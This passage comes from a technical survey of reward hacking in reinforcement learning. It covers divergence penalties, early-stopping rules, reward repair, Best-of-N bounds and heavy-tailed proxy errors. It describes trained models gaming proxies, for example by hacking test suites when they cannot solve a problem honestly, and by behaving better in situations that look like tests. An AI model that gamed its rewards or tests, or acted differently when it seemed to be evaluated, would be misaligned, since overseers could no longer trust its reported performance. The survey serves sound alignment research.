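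Their theorem covers any policy that only does things the reference policy sometimes does. With gains over the reference policy expressed in standard deviations of each reward, it states that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far a policy's visit counts have moved from the reference policy's. After both sets of counts are rescaled to add up to one, χ² is 1 less than the sum of each squared new count divided by its reference count. It becomes very large when a rare action becomes common.

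To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) to the proxy gain, and the rest must come from the true reward.

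This suggests training on the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). The reference policy has zero gain and zero penalty, so the best policy under this objective can't have a lower true return than the reference policy. Its true return may not be higher either, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that an improvement is hard to guarantee in general. But the inequality meets the third requirement because it holds for every policy, however long training runs and however capable the model is.

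### A rare exploit under two penalties

Chatbot developers already penalise distance from a reference policy, but they normally measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under the new policy than under the reference policy, then averages it over the new policy's responses. The logarithm grows slowly, so the penalty is mild on responses that were very rare under the reference policy.

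The earlier example shows how much this matters. Its exploit d starts with a probability of one in a million and has a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −1. The table gives the probability of d after training has fully maximised the penalised proxy.

| Penalty | Strength | Final probability of d |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.109 | 2.8% |
| KL | 0.054 | 99.7% |
| √χ² | 0.047 | 0.003% |
| √χ² | 0.023 | 0.006% |

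The first KL strength makes a 99 times as likely as b, which looks sensible, but halving it makes the policy mostly choose the exploit, d. The theorem recommends the first χ² strength, which would have to be about 47 times weaker before the policy mostly chose d. Unlike the argument from slow training, this protection doesn't depend on the network failing to find d.

The weak point is that the designer has to estimate r. Suppose the proxy reward for d is 2,000 instead of 2. The true correlation is then only about 0.2, but a designer who estimates it from 10,000 samples has a 99% chance of never seeing d and so getting about 0.99. If the penalty is based on that estimate, always choosing d earns a proxy reward of 2,000 and incurs a penalty of 47. The theorem remains correct, but the designer has used a wrong value of r, and ordinary sampling would almost never reveal the error.

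The correlation is also specific to one reference policy, so a developer who trains in rounds, using each finished model as the next reference, has to measure it again each time. In the settings that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, the correlation broke down under the policies produced by training without a penalty.

### Penalising actions or penalising visits

The KL penalty used in training chatbots compares what two policies do in the same situation. This is the same as comparing visit counts for a single response to a prompt, but not for longer tasks, where small differences in action accumulate. A policy that departs from the reference policy 1% of the time at each step departs at least once in 63% of 100-step runs, and one departure may lead somewhere the reference policy never goes. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a lower bound on the true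 gain.

The experiments used simulators of traffic, a pandemic, and insulin treatment, as well as a chatbot and a grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true return over five training runs (higher is better), with traffic and insulin in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
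| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Training on the proxy without a penalty produced a worse policy than the reference policy every time. In the insulin task, the penalty on actions allowed slightly smaller doses at each step, which over time took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The penalty on visits prevented this and achieved most of the possible improvement. In the pandemic task, it avoided harm but achieved little of the possible improvement.

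These results somewhat overstate how well every penalty works, because they use the best strength for each penalty, and choosing that strength requires the true return. The visit-count penalty is also approximate, because nobody can compute the divergence exactly for a large network, so a second network estimates it during training. For the chatbot, the "true" reward was a larger reward model, which the researchers didn't train on because they found that it could be hacked too.

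### The angle between rewards and when to stop

A developer can stop training early instead of pulling a policy back towards a reference. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a rule for when to stop, based on the angle θ between the parts of the two reward vectors that affect how policies compare.

Training on a proxy moves through the solid of possible visit counts roughly in the direction that increases proxy return fastest. If θ is below 90 degrees, the true return rises at first. When the path hits a face of the solid, it must turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward. With each further turn, the proxy return rises more slowly and the true return becomes more likely to fall.

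Suppose the designer knows that the angle is at most θ, but nothing else about the true reward. If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy, then some reward that fits this description makes an angle φ + θ with the step. That reward falls if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees. The developer should therefore stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ × |g_P|,

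where g_P is the relevant part of the proxy vector.

The stopping rule works for the cleaning robot that loses half a point for using water in the kitchen. The true reward is [1, 1, 1], the proxy is [1, 1, −0.5], and the angle between them is 54.7 degrees. The robot starts out cleaning each room with probability 0.9. Steepest ascent first raises the probabilities for the attic and bedroom to 1 and lowers the kitchen's to 0.85, which lifts the true return from 2.7 to 2.85. During this phase, the proxy return rises by 1.5 per unit of distance in the three cleaning probabilities, above the threshold of 1.22. After that, the robot can gain proxy return only by cleaning the kitchen less often, which yields 0.5 per unit. This is below the threshold, so the rule stops training where the true return peaks. Without the rule, the true return falls to 2.

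If the designer had believed the angle was under 19 degrees, the threshold would have been below 0.5 and training would have run to the end. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that underestimating the angle can leave the designer no better off than having no stopping rule. Overestimating it only makes training stop too soon.

The same paper tested the rule on small random environments, with proxies made by blending the true reward with a random one. True return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Stopping early prevented every such fall but also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This happens because the rule must be safe for every reward within the angle, and the return under most of them would have kept rising. A companion bound on the loss is weak. In the robot example, it guarantees only that the loss is at most 95% of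 the range of returns, while the actual loss is 5%.

The rule looks difficult to scale up to language models, partly because visit counts are hard to compute. Another reason is that, with a single prompt, the cosine of θ is the correlation between the two rewards when every possible response is equally likely. Nearly all possible responses are gibberish, so a reward model could be excellent on sensible text and still have an angle close to 90 degrees. Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation weights responses by how often the reference policy gives them, which suits language models better. The angle also changes with the environment, so an estimate made in a simulator may not hold after deployment.

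### A guarantee for two policies

A developer can also try to correct the proxy in the places that training has exploited. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a procedure for this. In each round, the developer trains a policy on the current proxy, asks people to compare its behaviour with a reference policy's, and fits a correction to the proxy. When people prefer the behaviour that the proxy rewards less, the correction tends to lower the reward for the behaviour they rejected and leave the other reward unchanged.

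The best policy under the repaired proxy is guaranteed to be no worse than the reference policy in any round where that best policy is the same as in the round before. Roughly, this is because people have already compared it with the reference policy, and the repaired proxy is consistent with every comparison. If that policy were worse, it would have lost comparisons and could no longer be the best under the proxy.

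The assumptions are demanding. The comparisons must contain no mistakes, cover everything that either policy does, and reflect how far each run fell short of ideal play. Training must also find the exact best policy. Nothing guarantees that the policy ever stops changing, so the earlier worry remains that each repair will lead to a new policy.

In experiments with simulated human judgements, the method produced policies better than the reference in all four environments, and matched or beat every alternative within the number of comparisons allowed. Further training on the repaired proxies left performance the same or better in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually made it worse in the insulin task. The repair there had worked for the policies in earlier rounds, but failed with longer training because optimisation reached policies that nobody had compared with any others.

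### Tolerances and planning horizons

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a guarantee that holds for every policy set at once. It concerns errors in a world model, meaning a learned simulation of an environment, and assumes that the reward is correct and lies between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest error in the model's predictions of the next state, in total variation, over all states and actions. With the tolerance ε introduced earlier, no inversion counts if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

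H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With γ = 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps and the highest possible return is 10. Ruling out inversions larger than 1 requires a model error of at most 1.2%. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, and the same guarantee requires an error of at most 0.01%. A simpler, slightly overcautious rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ).

If a proxy reward differs from the true reward by at most c for every action in every state, its return differs from the true return by at most c/(1 − γ), and no inversion exceeds that tolerance. The tolerance needed for reward errors therefore grows in proportion to the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), while the tolerance needed for model errors grows with the square of the horizon.

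Either way, neither longer training nor a stronger model can break the guarantee, because it doesn't depend on which policies training reaches. But it requires a limit on the proxy's largest error anywhere. Laidlaw and colleagues found that in many realistic cases proxies are off by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, and a developer who has fitted a reward model to human ratings normally knows only its average error.

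### Small average errors

Average error on the reference policy's own responses turns out to guarantee little. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove this for methods that leave a language model unchanged and use a reward model to choose among its responses. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the reference policy. Let C be the coverage coefficient, which averages how many times likelier a better target policy makes its responses than the reference policy does. For any such method, there is a true reward and a reward model with this error for which the chosen response falls short of the target policy by at least

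¼ × √(C × ε²).

If the typical error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and C is 10,000, the shortfall is 0.25. For example, a reward model that is completely wrong about one response in 10,000 and right about all the others has a mean squared error of 0.0001, but a method that selects the highest-scoring response may select that one.

A popular method of this kind is Best-of-N, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It limits the resulting policy because no response can become more than N times as likely as it was. Choosing the best of 100 responses returns the one-in-a-million exploit d at most 0.01% of the time, but this rises to 63% with a million responses. Huang and colleagues prove that performance degrades once N is too large, and they observed this on school mathematics problems. Their alternative uses a χ² penalty and doesn't get worse as N grows.

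Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, get a similar effect by adding random noise to the scores before choosing. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, the amount by which the chosen response exploits them stays finite however many responses the method draws. But the best amount of noise depends on C, which the developer doesn't know.

These results suggest collecting human judgements on responses from the policy that training will produce, as well as from the starting policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the loss using the proxy's error on labelled responses and a factor for how well those responses cover a range of policies, from the one that training on the proxy would produce to the one that training on the true reward would produce. This coverage factor can be arbitrarily large even when the error is small, so the method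 concentrates on reducing that factor. Since nobody knows which policy the true reward would produce, the developer has to name a class of plausible rewards and cover all of them. This addresses the problem that the policies to check depend on the proxy, but the guarantee is only as good as the chosen class.

### When closeness to the reference policy fails

The KL penalty can also fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if, under the reference policy, the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. In that case, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy return and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, but a true return no better than the reference policy's.

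Suppose an error of size t has probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. A policy that produces an error of 1,000 in 1% of its responses gains 10 in proxy return at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Producing an error of a million once in 100,000 responses gains the same 10 at a divergence of only 0.0003. So for the same gain, a more extreme exploit keeps the policy closer to the reference. If the probability of an error instead shrinks exponentially with its size, gaining 10 this way requires a divergence of about 10, however large the error is.

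Kwa and colleagues also show that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, gradually relaxing the KL penalty makes the true return rise without limit. But independence is a strong condition, and weaker versions of it aren't enough. In one of their examples, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error has mean zero at every value of the true reward, but its standard deviation is 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and it is exactly zero otherwise. Selecting for ever higher proxy reward then favors mediocre responses with large positive errors, and the average true reward returns to zero.

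The paper tested two open reward models, and their rewards looked light-tailed, though one result on random text was ambiguous. It also searched for text that one of the models would reward unusually highly. A policy that produced the best text from this search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in proxy reward. This is mildly encouraging, although the paper notes that a stronger search might find worse. It also concludes that KL penalties can't be the whole reason that training on human feedback has worked so far.

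A reward with an upper limit, such as 1 for passing a set of tests and 0 for failing, can't have heavy tails. But if the reference policy sometimes hacks, training can still reach a hacking policy without moving far from it. Full optimisation with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. If a model solves a problem half the time and hacks the tests 1.2% of the time, hacks can therefore never exceed about 2.3% of its answers. On a problem that the model never solves, only hacks pass, and a penalty of strength 0.1 lets the hacking rate rise from 1.2% to 99.6%. The penalty therefore works best on problems that the model already often solves honestly. This fits Gomez's finding that models hack mainly when they can't succeed honestly.

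### Imposed limits and expected limits

A fixed menu of finished systems, a cap on N and an enforced distance penalty all hold by construction, whatever the optimiser does, so they meet the first requirement without any theory of how networks learn. The simplest limit, a bound on total variation distance, also meets the second requirement without any knowledge of the proxy. If the new policy's whole behaviour is within 5% of the reference policy's in total variation, and returns lie between 0 and 1, the true return can't fall by more than 0.05. It can't rise by more than 0.05 either, so developers allow much more movement. A KL budget of 10 nats is enough for the new policy to always do something that the reference policy does once in 22,000 runs.

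Other limits are only expected to hold. A developer may expect training not to sample an exploit, gradient descent to prefer simple policies, or a small network to be unable to carry out a complicated trick. These expectations may be well founded, but they are predictions about a particular run and tend to fail the third requirement. For example, a larger production run samples rarer actions, and in the highway simulation that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied, only the larger networks learned to block the ramp.

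A developer may or may not enforce a limit on an agent's capability. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that when a proxy is fixed and scores only outcomes, avoiding catastrophe requires an enforced limit on capability. They compare an agent that knows its environment and picks whichever policy maximises the proxy with an agent that knows nothing. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot maximising a random reward might rearrange the whole world. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes.

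Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy which avoids catastrophe must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D grows with the gap between the safety threshold and what an agent could expect from maximising a random reward. If the threshold is 0.5, the expected level under a random reward is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits, which would fit in 300 kilobytes. They expect realistic requirements to be astronomically larger, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the designer would need millions or billions of fallback outcomes.

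That estimate depends heavily on how far the agent can generalise. The basic theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An extension allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but the argument that this barely helps assumes that a whole group is no easier to reach than a single member, which seems wrong for broad groups. Power grid operators avoid blackouts most of the time, for example, though it would be practically impossible for them to bring about one exact sequence of events over the next year. I would therefore treat the theorem as an explanation of how competence could lead to catastrophe, not as an estimate of how much information designers need.

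Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can be useful, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. For any positive amount of information, there is some proxy containing no more than that amount which, when optimised at some strength, lets the agent do better than an uninformed one. The result needs only the mild condition that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. But it gives no way to find the right strength, and the improvement may be tiny.

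They note that developers limit capability in practice by keeping the policy close to a reference or by stopping training early. Both also limit how useful the system can be, so they suggest updating the proxy continually as people see what the system does. They leave open whether a network trained with early stopping and deployed with frozen parameters is safe. Such a network doesn't explicitly maximise anything after training, although it might behave as if it did. Turner's argument is about this case, and the theorem doesn't settle the dispute because it assumes the kind of agent that Turner doubts training will produce.

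### What each side would do

Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validating it before deployment. They acknowledge that, with some care, developers have usually avoided reward hacking so far. For the longer term, they suggest looking at methods that don't simply maximise a reward, such as imitation learning and the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of what a reference policy would do. Picking from the top 1% makes no behaviour more than 100 times as likely as under the reference policy, so the quantilizer also limits the policy by construction. But heavy-tailed errors are a problem here too, because Kwa and colleagues show that under them, selecting a more and more extreme top fraction eventually brings no true gain.

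Turner would choose a reward based on the behaviour it builds at the stage of training when it is used. In Turner's view, a large error is no reason to reject a reward if it occurs only in situations that never arise in training, but a small error that arises often could be, if it teaches the wrong habit. This advice is harder to check in advance because it requires predicting what a network will learn.

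If a developer following Skalse and colleagues found a serious loophole that no training run had yet used, they would treat it as a reason to limit optimisation or change the proxy. Turner might leave the loophole alone if the network had already learned to do the task properly. The more cautious response seems right for current language models, because a model can learn about a loophole from its training text before ever trying it, and closing one often takes little work.

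In practice, neither side would trust a rising proxy return as evidence of good behaviour or keep optimising a fixed proxy without limit, and both would judge the finished network by what it does. Once training has ended and the parameters are frozen, the developer only has to compare the new network with whatever it would replace. If the developer can measure the true return of both, theorems about inversions among other policies don't affect that decision.

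That measurement has limits. If 3,000 independent test runs show no failures, developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, but detecting an exploit that occurs once in a million runs with the same confidence would take about three million runs. The tests must also resemble real use, which is harder when a model behaves better in situations that look like tests. Developers also have to keep the tests out of training. If they add a failed check to the reward, or keep retraining until the model passes, the check becomes part of the proxy and they need a new check.
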